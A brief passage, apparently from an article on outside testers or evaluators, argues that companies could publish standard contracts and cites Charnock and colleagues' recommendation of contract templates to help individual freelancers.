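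Testers will also find it hard to enforce their rights against a company with far more money. Companies could help by publishing their standard contracts, so that applicants could read them before applying and journalists could compare them. Charnock and colleagues recommend contract templates to save evaluators and companies time. A two-page template for individuals would save freelancers from negotiating these terms alone.
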